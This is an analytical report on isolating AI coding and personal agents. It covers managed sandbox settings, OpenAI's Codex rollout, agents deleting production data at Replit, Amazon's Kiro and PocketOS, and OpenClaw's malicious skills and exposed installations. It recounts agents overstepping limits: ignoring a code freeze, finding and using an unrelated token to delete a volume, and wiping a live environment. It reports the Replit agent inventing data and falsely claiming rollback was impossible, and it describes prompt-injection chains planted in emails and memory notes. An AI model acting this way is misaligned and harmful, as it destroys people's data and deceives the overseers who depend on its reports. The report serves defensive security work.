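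Administrators can use managed settings to make these choices for developers. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* described a short configuration for this in June 2026, and the company had added more controls by October. The steps for Claude Code are roughly as follows.

1. The administrator sets three switches. The first turns the sandbox on. The second stops Claude Code from starting if the sandbox can't run, and the third prevents Claude from retrying failed commands outside.
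2. The administrator delivers the settings, either as a file that device-management software places on each machine or through the company's Claude account. Claude Code's sandbox doesn't run directly on Windows, so the second switch makes the program exit at startup on Windows machines. Their users have to move to a container or to WSL2, a Linux environment inside Windows, or the administrator has to leave them out of the policy.
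3. The administrator locks the lists. A managed on/off switch overrides the developer's own choice, but Claude Code merges most lists from all sources, so a developer can add entries. Separate locks reserve the lists of readable folders and network domains for the administrator.
4. The administrator names the credentials to protect, because Claude Code has no built-in list. It can hide them from sandboxed commands or show a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real credential on requests to approved hosts. Placeholders need an experimental feature that opens encrypted traffic, and on a Mac they work only for credentials in environment variables, not for those in files.
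5. The administrator adds exceptions for approved tools that can't work inside the sandbox. As of October 2026, a project's repository can no longer supply these exceptions when managed settings require the sandbox. This matters because a developer may download a repository from a stranger.
6. Someone tests the result by asking Claude to run a command that the sandbox should block. Typing the command into Claude Code directly usually proves nothing, since commands that a person types there normally run outside the sandbox.

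The other makers offer similar controls, each with its own pitfalls. A Codex administrator can list the permission profiles that users may select, and OpenAI's *Permissions* specifies that Codex then denies every profile not on the list, including any that OpenAI adds later. This is safer than merging. But administrators can also assign different requirements to different groups of users, and according to OpenAI, if someone belongs to two groups, Codex applies only the first matching set. A restriction that appears only in the second set therefore does not apply to that person.

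In Cursor, an administrator can restrict the available modes from a team dashboard. However, if the company has blocked Claude 4.5 Haiku, perhaps for reasons unrelated to security, Auto-review can become unavailable, and developers then fall back to a mode in which the sandbox is optional. For Gemini CLI, Google's *Gemini CLI configuration* describes system settings that override user and project settings. However, a command-line option for turning on the sandbox takes precedence over settings files, so an administrator should check whether a system setting alone is enough.

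### What managed settings miss

An administrator can't use Claude Code's managed settings to lock the list of commands that run outside the sandbox or the list of extra folders that sandboxed commands may write to. A developer can still add to both lists in a personal settings file.

Developers have many reasons to add exceptions. As of October 2026, Docker did not work in Claude Code's sandbox. On a Mac, the command-line tools for GitHub, Google Cloud and Terraform (a program for managing cloud infrastructure) may fail to make secure connections. Most database drivers can't connect even to an approved host, because they don't use the sandbox's proxy. On Linux, a sandboxed command can't directly reach a server running elsewhere on the same laptop. In each case, Anthropic suggests running the command outside the sandbox.

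The developer with the web shop is likely to hit at least two of these problems, because the test needs a database that probably runs in Docker. Even if the exception covers only a single test script, the agent can edit that script if it is in the project folder, then run it with the developer's full access. Anthropic recommends reviewing the script at each prompt, so the protection again depends on a person reading prompts.

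Requiring the sandbox can make a developer's network approvals apply more widely. When a developer approves a domain and chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code normally saves that choice for the current project only. If managed settings require the sandbox, it saves the choice in the developer's personal settings, where it applies to all of their projects. An administrator can prevent this by locking the list of domains, but then has to handle every request for a new one.

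Even with the three switches set, tool servers on the developer's machine also run outside the boundary. To isolate those servers, a company has to run all of Claude Code in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandboxing program.

Managed settings also apply to only one maker's product. A company that lets its developers choose among Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI needs four policies in four formats, with different rules about which setting takes precedence. None of these policies affects an agent that the company has not approved, such as OpenClaw.

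Settings are hard to enforce on personal machines because these usually lack the company's device-management software. Settings delivered through a company account should still reach a developer who logs in with that account at home, but not one who uses a personal subscription. OpenAI requires its own staff to log in to Codex through the company's workspace, but that requirement is part of the managed configuration, so it presumably doesn't reach a machine the company doesn't manage.

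Build servers, which automatically test and package code, need separate arrangements because nobody is there to answer a prompt. For this case, OpenAI lists a setup in which Codex can only read files and never asks for approval, but an agent that has to repair the build needs more access. Build jobs also often run in containers, where the sandboxes of both Codex and Claude Code may fail to start. OpenAI advises using the container for isolation and running Codex inside it with Codex's own sandbox off. Anthropic offers a setting that lets Claude Code's sandbox start in a weaker form, but recommends it only when the container already isolates the agent enough.

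A company that copies its laptop policy to its build servers may find that the agent won't start. If it relaxes the policy on the servers, isolation depends mostly on the container, which another team may have configured for a different purpose. OpenAI warns that when Codex runs with full access in a development container, a malicious project can send out anything available in the container, including Codex's credentials.

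### OpenAI's own rollout of Codex

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026), a post of 8 May, describes how the company controls its employees' use of Codex. Its managed requirements let employees choose between a read-only sandbox mode and one that also allows writing in approved folders, but not full access. The network policy allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Codex keeps its login credentials in the operating system's protected store. An automatic reviewer handles requests to leave the sandbox.

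OpenAI also published parts of the configuration, which include several exceptions. Codex may write to a folder where developers keep their projects, not only to the current project. It may connect to services on the developer's own machine, which the product blocks by default. Some common commands run outside the sandbox without approval, including commands for viewing proposed code changes on GitHub and for reading logs from Kubernetes, a system for running containers on many machines.

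These exceptions resemble the complaints in Prasakis's survey, where users had trouble with local networking and file sharing. The exceptions are probably reasonable, since the approved commands only read information. But logs and code changes can contain text written by outsiders, so reading them can still expose the agent to prompt injection. If an injection succeeds, the agent can damage any project in the shared folder.

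OpenAI also relies heavily on logs. Codex records the user's prompts, approval decisions, tool call results and each connection that the network proxy allows or denies. When security software on a laptop reports unusual behaviour by Codex, another AI agent reads these records to work out what the user asked for and why Codex acted as it did, then passes its analysis to the security team. The company also uses the logs to see how often the network sandbox blocks or prompts, and where it needs to adjust the policy.

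OpenAI's post does not give the number of employees covered, the share of commands that ran outside the sandbox or the number of requests the automatic reviewer refused. These figures would help show how well enforcement works in practice. OpenAI also sells Codex and wrote the post partly to show customers how to manage it. The post is good evidence that a large company can impose a sandbox on its developers' coding agents, but weak evidence of how much the exceptions reduce security.

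## Coding agents that deleted production data

An administrator who has put every developer's agent in a sandbox still has to decide which of the company's systems each agent may log in to. Mistakes do the most damage in production, meaning the live systems and data that customers use. In July 2025 an agent on the app-building service Replit deleted a customer's live database. In December 2025 Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, reportedly deleted and rebuilt part of a working cloud service, and in April 2026 an agent running in Cursor deleted the production database of a small company called PocketOS. Each agent did this without breaking out of a sandbox, using access that someone had given it or left where it could find it.

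### Replit, July 2025

Replit lets people build and publish apps by describing what they want to an agent, which is often called vibe coding. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people running software businesses, tried it in July 2025 and posted about it daily. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025) recounts his posts. On 17 July he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. The next day he complained that the agent was hiding bugs behind invented data and false reports, and then that it had deleted his database.

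Lemkin had told the agent not to change anything. Fortune (2025) describes a "code and action freeze" meant to protect the live system, but the freeze consisted only of instructions to the agent. SaaStr's own account mentions eleven warnings in capital letters, although The Register quotes Lemkin on them when discussing a different error, a database of 4,000 fictional people. During the freeze, some of the agent's database queries returned no results. The agent then ran commands that deleted 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

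When Lemkin questioned it, the agent admitted the deletion and told him a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. This was false, and Lemkin reported on 19 July that the rollback had worked. The Stack (2025) notes that Replit's quick-start guide already described rollbacks as covering database changes. According to TechTarget, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, explained that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation. On 20 July Lemkin tried another freeze, and the agent broke it within seconds.

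Masad replied publicly that day in a post quoted by NDTV (2025). He called the deletion unacceptable and promised a refund, an investigation and a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. He also announced separate databases for development and production, the most important change. Until then, Replit apps had used one database for both, which Lemkin had not realised. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that the separation began as a beta feature.

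Replit's current documentation states that the agent can't modify the production database. It works on the development database and can see production data only through a read-only copy. When the user publishes a new version, Replit applies changes in the database's structure to production, but it first flags any that could remove data and asks for approval. The user can also test the new version on a temporary copy of production.

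This separation would have prevented the deletion, but it doesn't enforce a code freeze, as SaaStr notes. It also covers only the databases that Replit manages. Some apps keep their data with another provider and store the login in the app's saved secrets, which the agent can check. The owners of those apps have to separate the databases themselves.

### Kiro, December 2025

The public evidence about Kiro is thinner and comes mostly from anonymous Amazon employees who spoke to the Financial Times. According to The Standard's summary of the newspaper's February 2026 report, engineers let Kiro change a system used by customers, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The 13-hour interruption affected Cost Explorer, which customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS) use to track their spending. The AI Incident Database's *Kiro* page places the interruption in one region of mainland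 China. None of these reports mentions lost customer data, so the case is useful mainly for showing how the deletion came about.

Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions. According to the article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, the engineers did not need the second person's approval that is normally required. Amazon replied that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

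In its public statement, Amazon blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program can take on). It said the event affected one service in one of 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. It also called the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Outsiders can't settle the disagreement over the second event. In both accounts of the first event, Kiro was working with an engineer's permissions, which were wider than they should have been.

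### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. On 24 April 2026, the date given by the AI Incident Database, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. The founder, Crane, writes in the post *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The agent looked for a token that would allow the deletion and found one in a file unrelated to the task.

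PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. The token also allowed its holder to delete volumes, and this volume held the production database. Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. By Crane's account, the deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups, because Railway stored them in the same volume.

The most recent backup Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

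On 27 April Crane announced that the data had been recovered. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Railway explained (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*) that it keeps separate off-site backups for disasters, and that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable in the dashboard. A person who deleted a volume from the dashboard already had 48 hours to undo it, but deletion requests sent directly by a program, like the agent's, took effect at once. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to those too.

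Crane relies heavily on the agent's written "confession", in which it lists the rules it broke and says it guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. We should treat this text with caution, because a model asked to explain its actions produces a plausible explanation that may be false. The Replit agent, for example, was confident but wrong about rollbacks. Railway's account is better evidence, and it confirms that the agent found a token on the machine and used it to delete the volume. Crane's argument that written rules are only advice to a model has stronger support, because Cursor's instructions and his own project's rules were both in place and neither stopped the request.

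### Which boundary would have stopped the damage

The four boundaries of a sandbox would have made very different contributions in these cases.

| Case | Computation | Files | Network | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | No | No | Only by cutting the app off from its own database | Yes, if there had been a second database to log in to |
| Kiro | No | Probably not | No, if the task required changes to the live service | Yes, with a narrower role |
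| PocketOS | No | Yes, if the agent could not read the file with the token | Yes, if the task could be done without access to Railway | Yes, with no token or one that could not delete volumes |

File limits would have helped more in another kind of accident. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* (2026), which also advertises the company's sandboxes, describes how, in December 2025, a user asked Claude Code to clean up an old repository and lost their entire home folder. A sandbox that allowed writing only in the project folder would have prevented this, because the damage was on the machine where the agent ran.

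A microVM protects the machine it runs on, but a production database is usually on another machine. Suppose the developer with the web shop runs an agent in a flawless microVM on a laptop, but the project folder contains the password for the shop's live database, and the allowlist includes the database's address. The agent reads the password, connects and sends a command to delete the orders table. The network proxy allows the connection because the address is on the list, and the database server deletes the table because the password is valid.

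Keeping the password outside the microVM and having a proxy add it to the agent's requests doesn't necessarily prevent deletions either. The agent can't leak the password, but if the proxy adds it to every request to a given address, it also adds it to delete requests. The proxy would have to check what each request does, or the credential would have to lack permission to delete the data.

### Why the credentials are within reach

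An app needs a login for its database, and the easiest place for developers to keep it is a settings file in the project folder, which is also the folder an agent most needs to read. Many of these files end up in public. According to GitGuardian, a security company cited by Docker, public code changes on GitHub in 2025 contained 28.65 million new passwords, keys and other secrets, 34% more than the year before. Changes made with AI assistance contained secrets about 3.2% of the time, compared with a baseline of 1.5%. The figures don't show that AI caused the difference, since people who use it may also work on different kinds of projects. They also don't directly measure secrets that stay on laptops, where the PocketOS agent found its token.

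Developers also tend to create tokens with more access than they need. Railway offers tokens for a whole account, for one workspace, or for one project and environment, plus a separate login method for outside apps. Crane complained that Railway had no scoped tokens. Abdelwahab replied that the right scope existed, but conceded that Railway's set-up process made the broadest token the easiest to create.

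Crane also complained that a token can't be limited to particular operations, such as changing domains, and Abdelwahab's reply doesn't address this. The Daily WTF, a site about programming mistakes, confirms that even Railway's narrowest token allows any operation within its environment. If PocketOS needed to change domains in production, a token limited to production could still have been used to delete the production volume. Using the narrowest token would have protected the company's other projects, but probably not this database.

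According to the Amazon employees, the engineer and the agent shared one set of permissions. Most agents that developers start on their laptops also share the developer's permissions. Docker notes that such an agent has no identity of its own, so an administrator can't give it tighter limits, and that the logs may not show whether the person or the agent made a change.

In the Replit case, the app had no test copy of its data, so any agent that could test the app could also destroy its records. Small or new projects often lack a test copy. Lemkin's app was days old, and a second database may seem unnecessary until an app has real users, by which time the whole app already depends on the first database.

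### What the remedies demand

Short-lived, narrowly scoped credentials are the most direct remedy. If PocketOS had changed its domains twice a week, each time using a new token that expired after an hour, a usable token would have existed for 104 of the 8,760 hours in a year, about 1.2% of the time. An agent searching old files would almost certainly have found only expired tokens. Railway now offers agents a connection of this kind. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent can access, and the agent gets short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab claims this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, which is too strong. An agent can still misuse a token before it expires, and a fixed tool can still do harm if it can delete things.

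To introduce such credentials, an organisation has to list every existing token, work out which scripts depend on it, then replace and cancel it. Each cancellation may break a job that nobody remembered. The organisation then needs a system that issues new tokens automatically, or developers will go back to saving permanent ones. Giving agents their own accounts adds work, because someone has to decide what each account may do and update those permissions when the tasks change. The organisation also can't scope a token more finely than its provider allows.

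Separate databases would have kept Lemkin's records out of the agent's reach, but a test database has to stay similar enough to production for test results to apply there. On Railway's forum, one user (appsmith-1, in *Staging Environment Best Practices*) complained that their staging database kept diverging from production and causing login failures. The PocketOS agent was also trying to fix a credential problem in staging when it deleted the volume, so a badly maintained copy can lead an agent to look for other credentials. Tests also need realistic data, and a company that copies real customer records into the test database has to remove personal details first.

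Old arrangements can persist long after a provider changes its defaults. Under Replit's earlier system, a copied app connected to the same database as the original. Replit shut down these shared databases only on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after Lemkin's loss, and its documentation has instructions for owners whose published apps stopped working as a result. Even with separate development and production databases, changes to the structure of the data eventually have to reach production. Replit warns that if a user renames a column without confirming the change when publishing, the data in it is lost.

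Crane wants providers to make destructive operations require a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as approval by text message. Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for production access after the Kiro incident, although The Stack noted that Amazon did not explain who counts as a peer. Prisma's database tools detect when an agent is running them and refuse the most destructive commands until a person consents. This stops an agent that uses those tools, but presumably not one that connects directly to the database with a valid password.

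A second approval needs a second person who understands the change and is available when the change is urgent. If that person has to approve dozens of harmless changes a day, they will start approving without checking, as people do with permission prompts, so a company has to reserve second approvals for a short list of operations it can't undo. Automated jobs are another obstacle, because Railway's customers have scripts that rely on a request taking effect immediately, including scripts that delete things on purpose.

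Delayed deletion avoids most of this work, because nobody has to approve anything and the owner can reverse a mistake within the 48 hours. However, it protects only the objects it covers. Railway's delay applies when someone deletes a whole volume, so an agent that logs in to a database and empties its tables would not trigger it. Replit likewise keeps a removed database for seven days, but its documentation covers the recovery of deleted rows as a separate problem.

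A company needs backups to recover deleted rows. In both the Replit and PocketOS cases, the data was recoverable, and much of the harm came from the owner not knowing this. Lemkin believed the agent, which had told him otherwise, and Crane had to wait for Railway. If either had practised a restore, he would have known which copies existed, how old they were and how long recovery took. A practice run might also have shown Crane that PocketOS's ordinary backups were in the same volume as the data.

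A practice restore takes staff time and a safe place to put the restored copy. On Replit, for example, restoring a backup overwrites the current data, which only Replit's support staff can recover, so users must type a confirmation first. Backups also cost money to store, and at least one copy should be kept in an account that the agent's credentials can't open. A company that restores from a backup still loses whatever its customers entered after that backup was made.

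### AI failure or access-control failure?

Amazon says the Kiro disruption was an access-control failure that could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. According to Gizmodo, the company called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. There is a good case for this view, since a careless employee or a faulty script with the same role could have deleted the same environment, and anyone who stole PocketOS's token could have deleted its database. The main changes that Replit, Railway and Amazon made, which were separate databases, a delay and a second reviewer, are ordinary measures that would protect against people too. A company can also narrow a token's permissions quickly, without depending on another company to make its model reliable.

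One reason to call these AI failures is that nobody asked for the deletions. Lemkin had forbidden changes, and Crane's agent had a routine task in staging. Abdelwahab's company had good reason to focus on tokens, but he also writes that an agent works from an interpretation of its task, which can drift, and often lacks a person's understanding of what "production" means. He adds that people who notice a mistake tend to stop and ask for help, while agents tend to keep going. Companies have long given engineers broad permissions because they trusted them not to rebuild a live service to fix a minor problem. Those permissions become more dangerous if an agent inherits them without the same judgement. One senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

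Agents might cause more accidents than people even if they were equally careful, because they take more actions. Suppose that both make a destructive mistake once in 50,000 actions, and that a person takes 100 actions a day and an agent 5,000. The person would make one about every 500 working days, and the agent about every ten. These numbers are invented, and the real error rates are the main information missing from the dispute. Docker counts at least ten documented incidents with six coding tools between October 2024 and February 2026, but we can't use that count to compare agents with people without knowing how many tasks each completed safely.

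Madden (2026), who works on Prisma's database tools, proposes a third explanation in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*. He argues that the tools failed, because they should make a catastrophic action impossible to start. For years, Prisma's own tool responded to certain mismatches by offering to erase the whole database, and a single keystroke was enough to accept. His explanation is a version of the access-control view that puts more responsibility on the companies that make the tools. It fits PocketOS well, since Crane could not have created a token limited to domains.

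Amazon is right that better access control would have prevented the damage, but that doesn't mean AI was incidental. Permissions limit how much an agent can destroy, but the risk also depends on how often its behaviour leads it to try. A company that considers only permissions may keep giving agents the same roles as its engineers, provided that each role is configured as intended. The agent's behaviour is a reason to give it less access than the engineer has, even when the engineer's own role is correct.

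Amazon's retail business, which is separate from AWS, seems to have moved in that direction. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reports that an internal note from March described a "trend of incidents" and listed among the contributing factors new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established". According to *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, junior and mid-level engineers now needed a more senior colleague to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon called the review a normal part of its business. The new rule applied specifically to changes made with AI, although Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports that Amazon maintained that only one of the incidents involved AI tools directly and that faulty AI-written code was not the cause.

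## OpenClaw: a personal agent installed without company approval

Amazon could demand a review of AI-assisted changes because it knew its engineers were using AI tools. But companies often don't know whether their staff are using OpenClaw, a free personal agent that employees can install without asking anyone.

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released OpenClaw in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. It became Moltbot after Anthropic requested a name change, then OpenClaw at the end of January 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw*. Its popularity had surged by then. In February Steinberger joined OpenAI, which promised to keep the project open source. Pirch and colleagues report that by May more than 360,000 GitHub users had starred (bookmarked) the project, the sixth-highest total on the site. Stars measure interest rather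 than use, and there seems to be no reliable count of users.

OpenClaw appeals to people partly because they can talk to it through WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack or Discord, much as they would message an assistant. A program called the gateway runs on the user's computer, receives the messages and passes them to the language model the user has chosen. It can also start tasks on a schedule, so the agent can work while the user is away, and it keeps notes about the user in text files so the agent can remember preferences.

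### What it can reach

In an ordinary installation, OpenClaw has the same access as the user account that installed it. IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study by Singapore's digital regulator, points out that this access includes the keys, login tokens and session data that OpenClaw stores. The agent can also run shell commands and control a browser. If the user is logged in to a website in that browser, the agent can act there without the password.

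Coding agents have much of this access too, but more outsiders can send text to a personal agent. According to IMDA, OpenClaw may accept instructions from anyone in a shared Slack channel. It also reads emails and web pages, which can contain prompt injections, and these can persist in its notes. In IMDA's example, one planted instruction is to gather all financial data in one place, and another is to copy any such collection to an outside backup. Each looks reasonable, but together they make the agent send the company's financial data to a stranger the next time someone asks for a report.

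Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026), in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email*, looked for security problems in more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July 2026 and in 358 GitHub issues labelled as security-related. They found 521 instances of software weaknesses in the 162 posts and 180 issues that described concrete concerns. The largest group, 35.3%, involved access control. One user had connected OpenClaw to Discord and Telegram and complained that it sent messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. Another left it running overnight, and it got stuck repeating a failed task, using about two million tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for). The researchers did not verify that each weakness was exploitable, so the study shows what kinds of problem users report but not how common they are.

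### Add-ons from strangers

OpenClaw's add-ons, called skills, are mainly text files that tell the agent how to do something, sometimes with scripts attached. The agent follows the text, so a skill can do harm without malicious code. Users share skills on a public registry called ClawHub. When attackers flooded it in early 2026, publishing a skill required only the text file and an account more than a week old, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). Users don't necessarily choose each skill themselves. *VeriGrey* (2026) notes that the second most downloaded skill on ClawHub lets the agent find and add others by itself.

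Koi Security audited 2,857 skills and reported on 1 February that 341 (12%) were malicious. It had raised the count to 824 by 16 February, as the registry grew. By 5 February, other researchers had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. The skills installed software that stole passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets. Of the 703 malicious skills examined in *MalSkillBench* (2026), 86.3% claimed to need another program, which the user or the agent had to install first.

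A sandbox with no network access would stop the agent from downloading that program, but it would not help if the user followed the instructions and installed it on the laptop by hand.

ClawHub has since published the results of three automated scanners, but they are a weak substitute for review. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) counted 33,399 skills on the registry in March and 65,175 in June, and 78% of the June skills had neither a star nor a comment. The scanners disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three had assessed. Two people then judged a sample. Of the skills they thought deserved a closer look, the best scanner had flagged about 61% and the worst about 22%. The sample came from only 276 skills with complete records, and "deserves a closer look" is a much broader category than "malicious", so these rates don't measure how much malware the scanners miss. They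 do suggest that a clean scan is not proof of safety.

### Was the sandbox on by default?

OpenClaw has had an optional sandbox since at least January 2026, and it stayed off by default in the following months. OpenClaw's February documentation described Docker containers as an option and warned that tools otherwise ran directly on the host. Its June documentation still called the sandbox optional. A July copy of OpenClaw's guide and the September version of *Configuration — agent sandboxing* both listed it as "off by default". The developers added other places to run the sandbox, including a remote machine, but users still had to turn it on.

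Once turned on, the sandbox is fairly strict. By July its containers started with no network access, a read-only system and a separate empty workspace instead of the user's files. OpenClaw also blocked attempts to share common credential folders with the container. These defaults would stop many of the attacks described above, but package installations fail without a network, and the standard container lacks Node, which many tools need. If someone installed OpenClaw to sort their files and email, the sandboxed tools could not reach either by default.

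The sandbox also covers less than a user might expect. The gateway always stays on the host, and OpenClaw's minimal example of how to enable the sandbox uses a setting that isolates every conversation except the agent's main one. A user who copies the example therefore isolates group chats, where strangers may give instructions, but leaves the main conversation with full access. If the agent reads a malicious email during that conversation, any commands it runs in response still run on the host.

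A failed set-up can also leave the sandbox off. The installation guide for openskynet, a project derived from OpenClaw, describes a script that switches the sandbox off if it can't finish the set-up. This is meant to avoid a broken configuration, but a user who misses the warning may believe the agent is isolated.

### How many installations were exposed?

Several companies counted OpenClaw control panels they could reach from the internet. Anyone who gets into one can give the agent orders.

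| Date in 2026 | Installations | Who counted | What is known about the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 21,639 | Censys | Search for the control panel's page title |
| Early February | 40,214 | SecurityScorecard | A title search found 24,034, and the total rose during the study |
| Later in February | Over 135,000 | SecurityScorecard | An update to the same vendor's count |
| 31 March | 63,070 | Censys | Confirmed installations |
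| Around late March | Over 500,000 | Unnamed trackers | Second-hand figure with no method given |
| Undated | 605,904 | An online "watchboard" | The page promotes a commercial product |

The January figure in Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* is the easiest to check because Censys, which scans the internet, published its exact search. Most of the installations it found were reachable but still required an access token. The March figure comes from a post on longform.social, which describes both that figure and SecurityScorecard's 135,000 as sound measurements of different things. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, repeats the figure of 500,000. *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard*, by fanweixiao, describes the largest count.

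SecurityScorecard, which sells security ratings, was the source of the most alarming early claims. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that 63% of the installations were vulnerable and that the company linked 549 of them to earlier breaches, though this does not show that OpenClaw caused those breaches. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that attackers could run commands on 12,812 installations. That is 32% of the 40,214 exposed installations, so the 63% must count something broader or use a different total.

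The sources also disagree about why so many panels were reachable. According to SiliconANGLE and Techzine, OpenClaw accepted connections from any network by default. Censys reported that by default it accepted connections only from the user's own machine, and that some people had chosen to expose it. The default may have depended on how people installed it, since Akhond and colleagues mention a GitHub issue about how the Docker version of the gateway accepts connections. If Censys is right, most of the exposed users had changed a safe setting, probably to reach their agent from elsewhere.

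None of these counts shows how many employees run OpenClaw at work. A laptop behind an office firewall or a home router doesn't appear in an internet scan, even if its agent can read the company's email. Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) describes OpenClaw as "showing up fast in enterprise pilots" but gives no number, and there seems to be no published count of installations inside companies. This is the most important missing figure in the case, and companies with monitoring software on their machines could supply it.

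### Warnings, bans and isolated versions

Microsoft's post of 19 February advised against running OpenClaw on any standard personal or work computer. It said an organisation that has to evaluate OpenClaw should use a dedicated virtual machine or a separate physical one, with accounts created for the agent and no sensitive data. It also recommended reinstalling it regularly, on the assumption that an attacker will eventually get in. It suggested that not using OpenClaw at all may be the right decision for most organisations. Microsoft has not published evidence of how many users followed this advice.

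Meta and other AI companies had already restricted OpenClaw, according to an Ars Technica report that SoylentNews reposted in part. Jason Grad, who runs a web proxy company called Massive, told his 20 employees on 26 January to keep it off company hardware and away from work accounts. He says nobody had installed it yet. The head of a large software company saw no need for a special ban because its computers should already block everything except about 15 approved programs, though it is unclear from the report whether anyone checked that they did.

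Massive then changed its position. It tested OpenClaw on isolated cloud machines and in February released a product that lets OpenClaw agents browse the web through its service. Grad still did not allow the agent on the company's own systems without protections.

China's response was more forceful but also more contradictory. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* reports that in March the central government warned agencies and state enterprises not to install OpenClaw on office computers. National guidelines for other users recommended granting minimal permissions and limiting internet exposure. Meanwhile, a district of Shenzhen proposed subsidies of up to 2 million yuan (about $289,000) for OpenClaw applications, and Tencent built OpenClaw features into WeChat. TechRadar's *Chinese government cracks down on in-office OpenClaw use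 over potential security risks* found that enthusiasm remained strong among technology companies and local governments after repeated warnings. Government offices may have complied, but nobody has published figures on compliance. Belgium's cybersecurity centre also issued a warning, with no published follow-up.

The scans are only a rough check on whether any of this worked. Between the end of January and the end of March, the Censys count nearly tripled despite the warnings. But the number of users probably also grew, so the share who exposed their agent may have fallen. Techzine reported in February that most of the installations SecurityScorecard found ran versions older than the security update of 29 January, which suggests that many owners were slow to install it.

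Developers also built isolated versions of OpenClaw. Nvidia's NemoClaw puts the whole agent in a sandbox. Pirch and colleagues assessed four OpenClaw-style agents and rated only NemoClaw as fully implementing both sandboxing and network filtering, but they found that a malicious skill could still register its own tools or redirect trusted ones. Cloudflare, a network company, released Moltworker, which VentureBeat's *How to test OpenClaw without giving an autonomous agent shell access* describes as running OpenClaw in a microVM that disappears when the task ends.

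Other variants add little protection. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) tested 205 attacks on a variant called QClaw, and 55.1% succeeded. Some of these only collected information about the computer, but attempts to get credentials succeeded 85.7% of the time. Users who hear of a "safer OpenClaw" therefore have to find out what that version isolates. There are no public figures on how many people moved from the original to an isolated version.

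Users sometimes recommend isolation to each other. Akhond and colleagues collected 543 pieces of security advice from Reddit comments, and 17% concerned isolation, such as never running OpenClaw directly on your own machine. Another 27% concerned limiting the agent's access. The comments were on posts about security, so their writers were probably more cautious than the average user, and the study did not check whether anyone took the advice.

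### Why companies struggle to enforce isolation

A company can impose managed settings on a coding agent it has bought or approved. With OpenClaw, the employee writes the configuration, pays for the model and decides whether to turn on the sandbox. An administrator can't correct those choices without knowing that OpenClaw is installed. TechTarget's *OpenClaw security best practices for CISOs* notes that installing OpenClaw requires no administrator rights and that its network traffic has no distinctive pattern for ordinary monitoring tools to detect.

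A company can still find OpenClaw on computers it manages. Microsoft published searches that look for the agent's three names among running programs and list the skills users have installed. But a search by name can miss a variant with a different name, and it can't examine an employee's home computer. If the employee has connected the agent there to a work mailbox, company data can leave through a machine the security team has never seen.

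The second obstacle is that much of a personal agent's work involves the user's real accounts. This would remain a problem even if the company knew about every installation. An agent can't send a reply from a copy of a mailbox, whereas a coding agent can often work on a copy of a project and let the developer inspect the result before using it.

Suppose a customer service manager at the web shop wants OpenClaw to answer questions about late orders. If the company follows Microsoft's advice fully, the agent gets its own virtual machine, an empty mailbox and no customer data. This is safe, but the agent can't answer the questions. The company could instead forward only the order questions to a separate mailbox, give the agent read-only access to delivery dates, and let it write drafts for the manager to send. That would cover much of the work. However, a malicious customer could still plant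 instructions in an email to make the agent include someone else's order in a draft, and the manager would have to notice this before sending it. Someone would also have to build this setup, whereas the manager could install OpenClaw on a laptop and connect the whole mailbox without waiting for anyone.

IMDA accepts that users have to trade some safety for usefulness, and argues that they should do so deliberately rather than because they overlooked a default setting. This is sensible advice for a company, but when an employee makes the choice, the employee gets most of the benefit while the company and its customers bear much of the risk.

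### Ban it or offer an alternative?

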